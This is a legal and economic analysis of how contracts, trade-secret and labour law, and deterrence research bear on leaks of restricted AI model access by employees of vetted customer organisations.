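R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track. A hosted model has something close to one, since every request passes through servers that the developer or its cloud provider can shut off, but there is no such chokepoint for files that have already leaked.

The table shows who could face a penalty under each set of rules.

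| Rules | Who could face a penalty | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's contract | The customer organisation | Damages or an indemnity payment; loss of access |
| US trade-secret law | A person or company that knowingly takes or uses the secret, if the law reaches the conduct | Damages and injunctions; for individuals, up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government |
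| US export controls | A developer that gives access without a required licence; a customer or employee who unlawfully passes on controlled technology | Civil fines of roughly $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| China's vulnerability rules | A supplier that does not report a flaw in its product on time | Fines under China's Cybersecurity Law |

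## Why can an organisation be punished when the employee who leaked is not?

The engineer in the earlier example, who gave a friend an API key, signed nothing with the developer, so the developer can sue only the employer for breach of contract. To get money from the engineer, the developer needs a law that binds people who never agreed to its terms. The developer also has to identify the engineer, who must be able to pay.

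### Suing the employee

Trade-secret law could apply to an engineer who passed on confidential technical details of an unreleased model. It fits a shared key less well, because a key gives access to a service without revealing how the model works. The federal hacking statute is more useful against the friend, who used someone else's key, than against the engineer, who had permission to use it.

The employer has a simpler claim against the employee, since employment contracts usually contain a duty of confidentiality. But it may not want to sue, because its customers would learn that it had let restricted access leak. A lawsuit would also put evidence on the public record that the developer or the hospital could use against the employer.

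Whoever sues must first identify the engineer who leaked. If 40 people share one API key, the developer's logs show that someone misused the key but may not show who. Giving each user a separate account helps, but not if the leaker photographs a colleague's screen or describes a finding in conversation.

Labour law also limits what employers can recover from their staff. In Germany the limit depends on the degree of fault. The law firm von Engelhardt gives a rule of thumb that employees pay nothing for slight negligence, half for average negligence, and everything for gross negligence or intentional harm. The German Federal Labour Court once applied such limits only to dangerous work but later extended them to all work-related harm. If the damage is far out of proportion to the employee's pay, Global Workplace Insider puts the usual maximum for average negligence at three months' salary.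 In that case, an engineer on €90,000 a year who carelessly exposed a key would usually owe at most €22,500.

Employees who leak deliberately get less protection, but intent has to cover the damage as well as the breach. An engineer who lent a key to a friend out of enthusiasm meant to break the rule but probably did not mean to harm a hospital. A court might still treat lending the key as gross negligence and order the engineer to pay in full.

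An employer can also lose its claim because its own confidentiality clause is too broad. In October 2024, the German Federal Labour Court (2024) refused an employer an injunction against an employee who had used a pseudonym to email sensitive company information to the shareholders of a potential competitor. According to Orrick's *German Court Rejects Protection for Employer Despite Data Theft* (2025), the confidentiality clause was invalid because it was a "catch-all" so broad that it put the employee at an unreasonable disadvantage. A German customer that copies a developer's widest confidentiality wording into its staff contracts could end up with no enforceable clause.

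California employers generally cannot dock an engineer's pay to cover a loss from ordinary carelessness, and state law makes them reimburse staff for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. So the employer mostly bears the cost of accidental leaks. It could sue an engineer who gave a key to a friend, since that is not part of anyone's job, but it would have to prove its loss in court.

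Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer can make an employee promise liquidated damages, a fixed sum for breach, only for leaving early after the employer has paid for special training or for breaking an agreement not to compete. Leaking confidential information is not covered, so an employer that owed a developer $5 million under a fixed-sum clause could not have a matching clause with its Chinese staff. It could claim its actual loss from the employee, but if it collected through wages, it could normally take no more than 20% of each month's pay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so this rule matters mainly to developers that do.

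### People who did have to pay

Some individuals have paid, or agreed to pay, for breaking confidentiality. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to submit any writing about the agency for review before publishing it. He later published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without doing so, and had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the government his profits through a constructive trust, which treats money gained by a breach of trust as belonging to the person wronged.

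The court thought the alternatives would not deter anyone. Nobody could measure the harm, and it called nominal damages "a hollow alternative". Punitive damages would have required a trial, where the CIA might have had to reveal more secrets to prove its case. AI developers face a milder form of this problem. To prove what a leaked briefing was worth, they have to explain its contents to the other side, although judges can seal the evidence. Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens noted that the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, and he argued that neither statute nor contract authorised the remedy.

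Snepp was unusually easy to enforce a contract against. He had signed it with the agency itself, he put his name on the book, and a publisher owed him money that the court could redirect. Redirecting earnings would take nothing from a leaker who posted a model on 4chan for free.

The leaks before the 2019 release of the games *Pokémon Sword* and *Pokémon Shield* came closer to the situation of a vetted user. An employee of a printing company photographed pages of an unpublished strategy guide and shared them with a friend. The friend posted them in a Discord group, and another member spread them across the internet. VGC's *Two Pokémon Sword & Shield leakers have each been ordered to pay* reports that the employee and the man who spread the images each became liable for $150,000 under federal and state trade-secret law. GamesIndustry.biz's *Pokémon Sword and Shield leakers to pay $150,000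 in damages* reports that the sums came from a settlement, so no court had to decide what the leak had cost. According to GameLuster's *The Pokémon Company Leak Lawsuit Settled*, a judge had subpoenaed Discord, 4chan, Reddit and other platforms for information that could identify the source. The leakers had used services that kept records, and The Pokémon Company was willing to pay lawyers and forensic experts to follow those records.

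Tesla sued Martin Tripp, a technician at its Nevada battery factory, in 2018 for giving reporters confidential information about production problems. It blamed him for a $167 million fall in its market value, but the judge held that Tesla had not shown that the disclosures caused it, according to Reuters' *Judge narrows Tesla lawsuit against former employee, dismisses defamation counterclaim*. Fortune (2020) reported that Tripp eventually agreed to pay $400,000 and owed another $25,000 for revealing more after a judge had ordered him to stop. The $400,000 was a very large debt for a factory technician, but only about a quarter of one percent of the loss Tesla had alleged.

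Apple has sued several people over leaks. One was Andrew Aude, a software engineer who sent journalists thousands of messages containing confidential information, according to 9to5Mac. He used his company-issued iPhone (Apple World Today, *After lawsuit settlement ex-Apple engineer apologizes for leaking info*), which Apple was entitled to examine. The case ended in February 2025 with a settlement on undisclosed terms and a public apology. Aude wrote that leaking "was not worth it" and that it had ruined hundreds of professional relationships and derailed his career (MacTech, 2025). Apple may have required the apology, so it is poor evidence of how other engineers feel, but the damage to his career is easy to believe.

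Apple also settled with Di Liu, an engineer it accused of downloading thousands of documents three days before he left to join Snap (9to5Mac's *Apple settles lawsuit with ex-employee who stole Vision Pro trade secrets*). Liu had a contract with Apple, and his downloads left a record.

The case against Jon Prosser, who publishes videos about unreleased Apple products, has gone more slowly. Apple alleges that an acquaintance of one of its engineers secretly got into the engineer's phone and showed Prosser an unreleased version of the iPhone's software. Apple sued Prosser and the acquaintance in July 2025. Prosser did not respond in time, and the court entered a default against him in October. He later hired a lawyer and agreed to hand over documents he had not fully produced, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit* (2026). The judge set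 the default aside in June 2026 (9to5Mac's *Judge agrees to set aside default entered against Jon Prosser*), so Apple still had to prove its case against him nearly a year after suing. AppleInsider reports that the engineer had lost his job long before then.

In almost all these cases, the individual used their own name or left records on a system that the company or a court could search. Apple and Tesla could also afford to spend more on a lawsuit than they were likely to recover, perhaps to warn the rest of their staff. An AI developer could do the same, but it would usually be suing another organisation's employee, using evidence on computers it doesn't own.

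### How much does the threat amount to?

Economists often measure a threat by multiplying the size of the punishment by the chance of receiving it. Gary Becker used this approach in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh the likely cost of an offence against its benefits. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined people who cannot pay what they owe. A person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Together, the two ideas give a simple formula:

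*expected sanction = chance of having to pay × the smaller of the sum due and the person's reachable wealth*

Suppose an engineer has $100,000 that a court could take. The developer has a 50% chance of noticing the leak and, if it does, a 40% chance of identifying the engineer. It then has a 50% chance of suing and, if it sues, a 50% chance of winning and collecting. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that the engineer ever pays. These figures are invented, but 5% is not obviously too low, since nobody is publicly known to have paid after any of the AI leaks described earlier.

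A clause that sets damages at $100,000 therefore gives the engineer an expected loss of 0.05 × $100,000, or $5,000. If the developer raises the sum to $10 million, the expected loss is still $5,000, because the engineer has only $100,000 to lose. The larger number might frighten people who do not do this calculation, and the next section tests that possibility against studies of real behaviour.

A person's reachable wealth can be smaller or larger than their savings. Creditors may be unable to take some pensions and part of a home's value, but a court can order an employer to hand over part of a debtor's future wages. US federal law generally caps this at 25% of take-home pay for ordinary debts. An engineer with a good salary and few savings therefore has more to lose than those savings. In the United States, bankruptcy may not cancel a debt for deliberate and malicious harm.

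Even rich individuals can owe more than they have. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and soon joined Uber, lost an arbitration that awarded Google $179 million. He filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, listing assets of no more than $100 million.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan write that economists have tended to use "judgment-proof" (for people who cannot pay) and "disappearing defendant" (for people nobody catches) interchangeably, and they argue for keeping the terms apart. The distinction is useful here because the two problems have different solutions. Better logging makes the developer more likely to catch the engineer, but it does not increase the amount the engineer can pay. Once the sum due exceeds the engineer's wealth, raising it further does not strengthen the threat, but better logging still does.

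The engineer's employer faces a much larger expected loss. Suppose access to the model is worth $4 million to the company, and the developer has the same 50% chance of noticing the leak and a 60% chance of then tracing it to the company's account. The developer can revoke access without identifying the employee responsible or going to court. The company therefore has a 30% chance of losing $4 million, an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is 240 times the engineer's.

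The company's bank balance does not limit this sanction either, because the developer only has to withdraw access, not collect money. The threat does weaken, however, as alternatives appear. If a rival releases a comparable model and access to this one becomes worth only $400,000 more than the alternative, the expected loss falls to $120,000.

### Making the employer answer for the employee

The engineer does not pay the company's $1.2 million, so it can influence the engineer only through what the company does in response, such as choosing more carefully who gets access. This is the usual argument for vicarious liability, an employer's legal responsibility for wrongs its employees commit in their work. Shavell suggests that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control the person who might do harm.

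Employers can run background checks, train staff, give each person a separate account, and notice when someone downloads far more than usual. They also decide who gets promoted. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, argues that this leverage over employees makes managers natural targets for incentives to control corporate crime, even when the managers have committed no crime themselves.

However, an employer may not be vicariously liable when an employee acts for personal reasons. In 2014 an internal auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because he resented being disciplined. Many of them sued Morrisons, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the company was not vicariously liable because the auditor had been pursuing a personal vendetta, not doing his job. The same reasoning could protect the employer of an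 engineer who gives a friend a key to impress them.

A company that receives a leak can also escape liability under trade-secret law, as xAI's failed suit against OpenAI showed. Plaintiffs still try to hold the organisation liable. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over an alleged scheme to take Apple's confidential hardware information (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*).

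A contract can make a customer liable to the developer for an employee's leak. OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, so OpenAI does not have to show that the company did anything wrong or that the engineer was acting in the course of employment, which was the issue in Morrisons. That ruling would therefore not give the customer a defence to OpenAI's claim.

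In the Pokémon leaks, Nintendo had sent an early copy of the game to FNintendo, a Portuguese fan website, which passed it to a reviewer who leaked pictures. FNintendo stopped working with the reviewer, admitted its part and acknowledged breaking a confidentiality agreement, according to the statement published by Nintendo Life (2020). Nintendo still ended its 11-year relationship with the site. In a joint statement quoted in VGC's *Nintendo cuts ties with website after Pokémon leaks*, Nintendo and The Pokémon Company blamed both the reviewer and the site for mishandling the material.

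Nintendo could cut off FNintendo's access without proving a loss, which would probably have been difficult because the games sold 16 million copies in about six weeks. The printing company's employee, by contrast, owed money only after a lawsuit. It is harder to tell whether losing access hurt FNintendo enough to make other websites more careful, but a site that covers Nintendo games has an obvious reason to care about getting early copies.

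### Organisations that cannot pay either

A small organisation can also be judgment-proof, which weakens its reasons to take care. The security firm with $2 million in assets and a possible $20 million liability could spend $35,000 a year on better control of its keys and cut the annual chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm by $300,000 a year (1.5% of $20 million), far more than the controls cost. But the firm can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss would fall by just $30,000, and it would not buy the controls if it looked only at the money.

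Shavell found that such a party has a stronger incentive under a negligence rule, which makes it liable only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the contract said that a customer with the specified key controls owed nothing after a leak. It would then make sense for the firm to spend $35,000 on the controls, because they would remove its whole expected loss of $40,000 (2% of $2 million).

OpenAI's addendum takes the other approach and holds even a careful customer responsible for a leak through its credentials. A negligence clause might make small customers more careful, but the developer would have to specify the precautions, check them and bear the loss when a careful customer leaked anyway. The choice matters much less for a large bank, which can pay the whole $20 million. Under the existing terms, the bank would save $300,000 a year by spending $35,000.

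Another solution is to require customers to have insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that such requirements can improve incentives but may exclude parties who ought to take part. Requiring $20 million in cover would exclude many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who are among the people a defensive programme most needs. Insurance also tends to improve care only when the insurer can observe that care. An insurer could check whether a firm gives each engineer a separate key, and might charge less if it does, but could not easily check whether the engineers talk about their findings in a pub.

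### When a company is better off not looking

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that making a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from investigating them. Monitoring deters some employees from offending, which reduces the company's liability, but it also uncovers offences that the authorities would have missed, which increases it. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not monitoring.

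The same can happen to a vetted user. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a leak in any year, and the developer has a 20% chance of discovering it. A discovered leak costs the company $5 million in lost access and indemnity payments. The company's expected cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year.

If the company reviewed its access logs every week, its engineers would be more careful, and the chance of a leak would fall to 7%. But the reviews would uncover most leaks, and the company would have to report them, so 80% would come to light. The expected cost would rise by $180,000 a year to 0.07 × 0.80 × $5 million, or $280,000, even though the reviews would prevent almost a third of leaks. That doesn't include the cost of doing the reviews.

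OpenAI's addendum creates this problem by combining a duty to report with unlimited liability, and it does not promise better treatment to a customer that reports promptly. A company that finds a leak still has a reason to report it, because hiding it is a further breach. But the addendum does not expressly require companies to review their logs, and a company that never reviews them may have nothing to report.

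The objection is strongest for old leaks, where the customer has the most incentive to stay ignorant and the developer is least likely to discover the leak by itself. The size of the indemnity depends on the harm to third parties, which an early report can reduce. If a key leaked this morning, the customer wants OpenAI to block it before anyone attacks a hospital, because the customer could have to pay for the hospital's losses. If the attack happened six months ago and nobody knows how the criminals got in, a report would only connect the customer to a $20 million loss.

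Good monitoring by the developer reduces the problem. If the developer would find 60% of leaks on its own, the company's expected cost without reviews would be 0.10 × 0.60 × $5 million, or $300,000. Weekly reviews would then save the company $20,000, so they would pay for themselves if they cost less than that.

In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen argued that civil fines are not enough and that prosecuting companies is still necessary. The problem arises when a company pays the same penalty whether it found and reported the wrongdoing or looked away.

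### Personal undertakings and dismissal

A developer could ask each engineer to sign a short confidentiality agreement with it directly. If the engineer leaked, the developer would have its own contract claim, as the CIA did against Snepp. The signature would also prove the engineer knew the information was secret, which would help with a trade-secret claim or an emergency injunction.

The agreement would not increase the engineer's ability to pay. In the example above, the administration around it would probably help more than the agreement itself, because the developer would have a list of named people and could give each one a separate login. If that raised the chance of identifying a leaker from 40% to 80%, the chance of payment would double to 10% and the expected sanction would rise from $5,000 to $10,000. The developer could get most of that improvement by issuing separate logins without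 the agreement.

The wording would need to be narrow, at least in Germany. After the 2024 ruling, SKW Schwarz's *No Trade Secret Protection Through Catch-all Clause in Employment Contract* (2025) advised employers to revise their clauses or sign separate NDAs with staff. A one-page agreement that names the model and the confidential material is more likely to be upheld than a promise to keep everything secret forever.

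Personal agreements are also less effective against careless leaks than they appear. If a developer sued a German engineer for a slightly negligent mistake, the engineer could ask the employer to cover the whole claim, and Californian law might produce the same result. The employer would then pay, but the developer could have pursued it directly. Some engineers would also refuse to sign, because someone on a salary has little reason to accept personal liability so that their employer can use a better security tool.

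Dismissal works even on people with no savings. It also doesn't require anyone to sue the engineer or collect from them, which were the least likely steps in the earlier calculation. With a 50% chance that the developer notices the leak and a 40% chance that someone then identifies the engineer, there is a 20% chance that the employer finds out and fires them. If losing the job costs the engineer $75,000 in pay before they find another, the expected loss is $15,000. That is three times the expected loss from the lawsuit, and the engineer faces both.

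The developer cannot dismiss a customer's employee, but the contract could require the customer to investigate, remove the person's access and tell the developer what it did. Employers in most American states can dismiss an engineer at once on strong suspicion. A German employer needs a serious reason to dismiss someone without notice and must do so within two weeks of learning the facts. In every country, the contract should exempt the protected reports described in the section on disclosures that a contract cannot forbid.

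People who are already leaving, as Liu was, have little to fear from dismissal. A customer can limit this risk by closing an engineer's access on the day they resign. Apple said it would have done so if Liu had told it he was leaving to work on another company's product.

Prison is the other sanction that does not depend on wealth, and Shavell lists it among the remedies for people who cannot pay. The Morrisons auditor was sentenced to eight years. A developer can report a suspected crime but cannot decide whether anyone prosecutes it, so it can't reliably threaten an engineer with prison at sign-up.

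### Lighter sanctions for prompt reporting

The direct answer to Arlen's objection is to charge a company less if it reports a leak. In a 1997 article, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a high default penalty, with reductions for companies that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate. Suppose the developer in the earlier example promised to charge the customer $1 million instead of $5 million for a promptly reported leak. With weekly reviews, the customer's expected cost would be 0.07 × 0.80 × $1 million, or $56,000, compared with $100,000 without them. The reviews would be worth doing if they cost less than $44,000 a year.

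Governments already make offers like this. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase is encouraging, but cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will do so first. A vetted user that finds a leak in its own logs has no rival who might report it first. Aviation may be a closer comparison. American pilots who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, on the theory that regulators gain more from learning about mistakes than from punishing them.

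A contract with a vetted customer could promise that if the customer reports a leak within 24 hours of discovering it and hands over its logs, the developer will suspend only the affected credentials. The promise should exclude leaks that senior managers ordered or knew about, and reports made after the developer has started asking questions. Otherwise a customer could sell access and confess when it was about to be caught.

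Reducing the indemnity would cost the developer more than being generous about access. If the developer capped a reporting customer's share at $1 million and the hospital won $20 million, the developer would pay the other $19 million. It might reasonably prefer to be generous about access and leave the indemnity as it is, but the customer would then still have some reason not to investigate old leaks.

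OpenAI can already treat a customer leniently, because the addendum gives it full discretion over how to respond. But a compliance officer who finds a suspicious login has to decide whether to report it without knowing how OpenAI will use that discretion. A written promise of leniency would make that decision easier, while an unwritten habit would help only customers who had heard about it. Even a written promise could not fully protect customers, because a government might order OpenAI to cut off one that had reported everything on time.

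## Do NDAs and stated penalties change what people do?

A contract can influence people more than the expected cost of breaking it suggests. An engineer who worked out the 5% chance of ever paying for a leak, as in the earlier example, would have little to fear from an NDA, but few people do that calculation. Some keep a promise because they made it, and others fear a lawsuit that nobody would bring. A stated penalty can also backfire if it makes a leak look like something a person can simply pay for.

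Nobody seems to have published a study of how NDAs or stated penalties affect vetted users of an AI model. The closest evidence comes from employees with complaints about their employers, students offered money to break a deal, and parents who picked up their children late.

### After three states narrowed NDAs

Changes in the law are a better test of what NDAs do than comparisons of workers with and without them, because employers that use NDAs also differ in other ways. Between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois brought in laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. The laws did not change the protection of trade secrets.

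*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously. The average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers also wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs, but no more on the advantages.

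A 2022 working paper, also by Sockin and colleagues, describes the method in detail. Its main analysis used 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021 and a survey of the share of workers in each industry who had an NDA, which ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

Within the three states, the economists compared the change in ratings in industries with many NDAs to the change in industries with few. This removed the effect of anything statewide, such as new rules on harassment training. They then subtracted the same difference for the other states, which removed the effect of nationwide changes in those industries. The remaining drop in ratings was 4.7%, and the remaining rise in mentions of harassment was 22%, both slightly smaller than in the final study.

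These changes are modest in absolute terms. A 4.7% drop is about 0.16 of a star on a five-star scale. Only 1.9% of reviews mentioned harassment, so a 22% rise adds about four reviews in every thousand. Glassdoor's anonymity probably made the effect smaller, because people who trusted it could already write what they liked. That trust has limits, since employers have filed over 100 lawsuits to make Glassdoor identify reviewers.

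Another result suggests that people stayed silent before the laws partly out of fear. After the laws, people who left a low rating were about 23% less likely to hide their job title. If they had still feared their employer would recognise them, they would probably have hidden it more often as their reviews became harsher.

In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, which covers NDA laws in 13 states, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that safety and other working conditions improved after the laws. Workers apparently complained more even though conditions had improved, so worse workplaces don't seem to explain the fall in ratings.

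The effect of the NDAs is harder to separate from that of the laws' other provisions. The same laws strengthened workers' protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues point out, so some of the new reviewers may have become less afraid of losing their jobs, and may never have been very afraid of being sued.

People also seem to have talked more to journalists. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) tracked news coverage of 2,293 American companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, companies based in the three states got 0.243 more articles per quarter than companies elsewhere, on an average of 3.9. The increase came from non-financial news, including articles on legal issues and crime, while financial news did not change. This makes it less likely that reporters had just become more interested in Californian companies, since they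 would probably have written more about earnings too.

Articles that cited employees or unnamed sources rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one extra article per company every 17 years. Coverage of misconduct rose by a similar 0.012, with weaker statistical support. Some of the unnamed sources may not have been employees. But the true increase in contact between staff and reporters could be larger, because most of it leaves no trace in an article.

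The rise in non-financial news came from companies with many employees. Holstead and colleagues suggest that large employers have more trouble identifying who talked. If they are right, removing the contractual threat changed little at small companies because staff there still expected to be identified. But large companies also have more people for a reporter to call, and the Glassdoor study found no clear difference between large and small employers.

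Reports to the authorities matter more than reviews because a false report can get the person who filed it into trouble. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces in states that restricted NDAs had significantly more safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. The 2022 Glassdoor paper estimated a 43% rise in inspections that began with a complaint, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could have been zero. It also found 26% more sexual harassment charges filed with the federal employment regulator, but this comparison was weaker because those records don't list the industry.

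### From complaints about work to leaks of a model

Reviews, news stories and official complaints all moved in the same direction, so the legal risk of breaking an NDA probably silences some people. Others break their NDAs anyway. In *I work with people considering breaking their NDA to tell a story*, Steinhorn (2024) describes five years as a media adviser and ghostwriter for people who did.

None of these studies measured leaks of trade secrets, because the laws did not change the rules on trade secrets. An employee who has seen harassment may feel a duty to speak, which an NDA discourages. An engineer with access to Mythos Preview usually has no such reason to share it, and may well agree that a tool for finding security flaws should stay with defenders. The legal threat might then make little difference. No Glassdoor reviewer faced a temptation like a buyer offering $50,000 for access,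 so the studies can't show whether an NDA would overcome it.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose an NDA reduces leaks as much as it seems to reduce complaints about harassment. The 22% rise was for an industry in which about 60% of workers had NDAs, so the rise among those workers was presumably closer to 37%. This implies that before the laws, NDAs were preventing about 27% of the mentions these workers would otherwise have made. In the earlier example of 5,000 people with access, cutting each person's chance of leaking by 27% would lower the chance of at least one leak in a year from 63% to about 52%. That would be worth having, since an NDA takes only a signature, but the developer could still expect a leak about every other year.

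### When a penalty becomes a price

A liquidated damages clause states how much the signer will owe for a breach, which an ordinary NDA doesn't. Several experiments suggest that stating the amount can make people more willing to break the contract.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described the best-known case in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres gradually rose to about double, with no such rise at the four centres without a fine. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the parents kept coming late.

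Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for the teacher's time. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness until the fine showed them that the worst consequence would be a $3 charge.

Contracts can have a similar effect. In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2010) used web questionnaires to ask people for the smallest gain that would persuade them to break an imaginary contract. Some read about a contract with a liquidated damages clause, while others read an otherwise identical story in which "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. Those who saw the clause were willing to break the contract for less.

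Her explanation is that people normally treat a contract as a promise and feel that breaking it is wrong even if they compensate the other side. When the contract names a sum, they think both sides have already agreed that payment is an acceptable alternative. As *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?* summarises the idea, many people then see the contract as a promise either to perform or to pay.

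*The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages* (Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people performed less well when the other party to their contract stipulated the damages, but not when the damages came from outside the contract. Ellias, in *Ben Depoorter on the Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, attributes this to resentment. For example, a plumber may work less carefully for a customer who insists on a penalty clause.

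A developer needs its customers to be careful in ways it can't see, such as keeping engineers from sharing logins when they are in a hurry. A customer that resents the contract may do only what the developer can check. The result for damages set by an outside source suggests that customers might resent the amount less if it came from a statute or an industry standard, but nobody has tested that with vetted users.

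A $5 million clause is less likely to backfire than the day-care fine and the questionnaire suggest. The fine was $3 at centres that charged several hundred dollars a month, so parents could easily decide that an extra hour was worth it. Few companies would decide that a breach was worth $5 million. The questionnaire was meant to apply to real contracts, but respondents had no real money at stake.

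People don't reliably predict what they would do for imaginary money. *Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) mentions respondents who, when asked what profit would make them break a contract, write a number and fill the rest of the line with zeros. Such answers probably exaggerate how loyal people are. This matters less for Wilkinson-Ryan's 2010 result, because it compares two groups that both answered hypothetical questions.

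For the 2014 paper she also ran a game with real money. One player promised to split $12 equally with a partner, who then gave up a small sum so that the player would have the $12. The player then got an unexpected offer to spend $10 of it to take part in another task worth between $11 and $30. If the player kept the promise, the two each got $6. A player who took the offer kept the whole payout from the new task and left the partner with $2.

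Of the players who faced this choice, 18.6% would break the promise for any profit, and 27.9% would keep it even when offered the largest profit, $24. The rest would break it if the profit was large enough. Players were anonymous and faced no penalty, so only the promise held them back. The result suggests that many people who sign an NDA will keep it whether or not the developer could sue them, though it would be risky to assume that 28% of engineers would turn down $50,000.

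The game also suggests that people who will break a promise for any profit need to expect a real penalty, while those who would refuse $24 to break one may not need any. A fixed sum could make the first group more careful, but it could make the second group less careful if they come to see leaking as something they can pay to do.

They would probably still see selling access as worse than other breaches. *Breach Is for Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) cites an earlier experiment in which people wanted higher damages from someone who broke a contract to take a better offer than from someone who broke one to avoid a loss. An engineer who sells a key is taking a better offer, while one who uses a colleague's login to stop an attack on a hospital is avoiding a loss and may feel little guilt.

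Steve Walt reviewed the experimental case for changing the law on liquidated damages and concluded that the results support inferences only about a limited range of situations. Leaks fall outside that range because the person who breaks the contract in the experiments does so openly and pays, while a leaker usually hopes that nobody will find out. A person who expects to pay nothing has no reason to think of the fixed sum as a price.

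The price effect is more plausible for an organisation's open decisions. Suppose a security firm could earn $8 million by letting a client use its restricted access, and the contract fixes damages at $5 million. A manager could argue that the firm would still be $3 million ahead. But if the developer would also withdraw access worth $4 million, the total cost would be $9 million and the firm would lose $1 million.

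A contract can therefore reduce the risk by stating that paying the penalty does not buy permission and that the developer may also revoke access and seek an injunction. This addresses Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation, because the customer no longer has reason to think the fixed sum is the worst that can happen. It may do less to address the first.

If the firm can hide what it is doing, and the developer has the earlier 30% chance of tracing a leak to it, the expected cost falls from $9 million to $2.7 million. The firm would then make a large profit on average by cheating.

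### More likely or more severe?

Criminologists have found that the chance of punishment and its size are not equally effective deterrents in practice, although doubling either one has the same effect in the expected-sanction formula, as long as the leaker can pay.

Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime far more than the severity of the punishment. In a 2017 review for economists, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found good evidence that crime falls when cities employ more police, but much weaker evidence that it falls when sentences get longer.

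One reason is that many offenders don't know what sentence they face. Another is that the last years of a long sentence are too far away to worry about. Gary Becker, whose 1968 model the formula follows, pointed out that a person who dislikes risk should respond more to severity than to certainty. If offenders respond more to certainty, they may enjoy taking risks, or they may not calculate the way the model assumes.

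Nagin's conclusion was mostly about street crime, but Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) found something similar among Danish taxpayers with jobs and bank accounts. The researchers worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a large random sample of returns. Taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of the income that an employer or bank also reported to the authority, but about 40% of the income that only they reported. Often the same people reported the first kind of income honestly and hid some of the second.

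A developer has its own record of a vetted user's requests to a hosted model, much as a tax authority has a bank's report of someone's income. What an engineer tells a friend in a pub is more like income that only the taxpayer reports. On this evidence, a developer that logs each person's use, and tells them it does, would reduce key sharing much more than it would reduce leaks of findings by word of mouth.

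Catching people early and giving them short, quick and predictable penalties may also matter, but trials have had mixed results. Hawaii's HOPE programme sent people on probation to jail for a few days almost every time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a trial reported in 2009, HOPE participants were 55% less likely than other probationers to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial with about 1,500 probationers in four other places found almost no difference in new arrests.

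A developer that suspends an account for a week whenever it sees a shared key would be using the same approach. It might work better on vetted users, who can probably control their behaviour better than people addicted to drugs and have more to lose. The second trial's disappointing results are still a reason to measure how well the approach works before relying on it.

People also have to hear about enforcement before it can influence them. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases in which the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, named employers that had broken the rules. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry by the same amount as 210 extra inspections would have.

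Such publicity also makes employees more likely to speak up. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry after an OSHA press release. Tips rose more when the release got news coverage or mentioned the regulator's whistleblowing programme.

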